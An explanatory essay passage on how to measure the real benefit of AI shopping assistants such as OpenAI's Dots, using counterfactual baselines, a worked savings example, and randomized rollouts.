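Some assistants now go beyond advice. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (December 2026) describes assistants called Dots, which can look for a cheaper internet deal when a bill rises. They can also detect that a television the user recently bought has dropped in price by $300 and request a refund once the user approves. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that some US subscribers can also use a feature called Wallet to complete purchases within ChatGPT, again with their approval. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Meta sells a rival assistant, Muse.

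If an agent bought things without asking, the user couldn't ignore its bad choices, so its accuracy would matter more than an adviser's. But the gain would still depend on what the user would have done without it. Claiming the $300 refund is worth almost $300 to someone who never checks prices after buying, but it only saves a few minutes for someone who always does.

Suppose an agent moves 100 people to an internet deal that saves each of them $120 a year. Without the agent, 75 of them would have done nothing, and the other 25 would have found a deal that saved $150. The agent's records show an average saving of $120, but the average gain over what they would have done themselves is 120 − 0.25 × 150 = $82.50, plus the effort saved. Each of the 25 who would have found the better deal is $30 a year worse off, unless avoiding the search is worth that much to them.

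Asking users to approve a new deal may not protect them. They would probably compare it with their current bill and approve it, since they haven't looked for a better deal. Approval can prevent choices that are plainly worse than doing nothing, but it is less likely to catch those that are worse than what users would have found themselves.

The baseline also becomes harder to observe. A shop can see what people buy when it hides its recommendations, but someone who hands over a task makes no choice of their own to compare with the agent's. For unrequested suggestions, a company could withhold a random share of its alerts and count how many users claim the refund themselves, though some would lose money. It can't reasonably withhold help that users have requested, but it could give the agent to randomly chosen subscribers first and compare their bills and purchases with those of subscribers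 still waiting. The comparison would need to start before people came to depend on the agent and stopped checking prices.

OpenAI released Dots in stages, by subscription plan rather than at random. Ortiz reports that subscribers to the more expensive Pro plan got access in September and Plus subscribers in December. Comparing the two groups between those dates would not give the right baseline, because Pro subscribers probably differ from Plus subscribers in how they shop and how much they spend.
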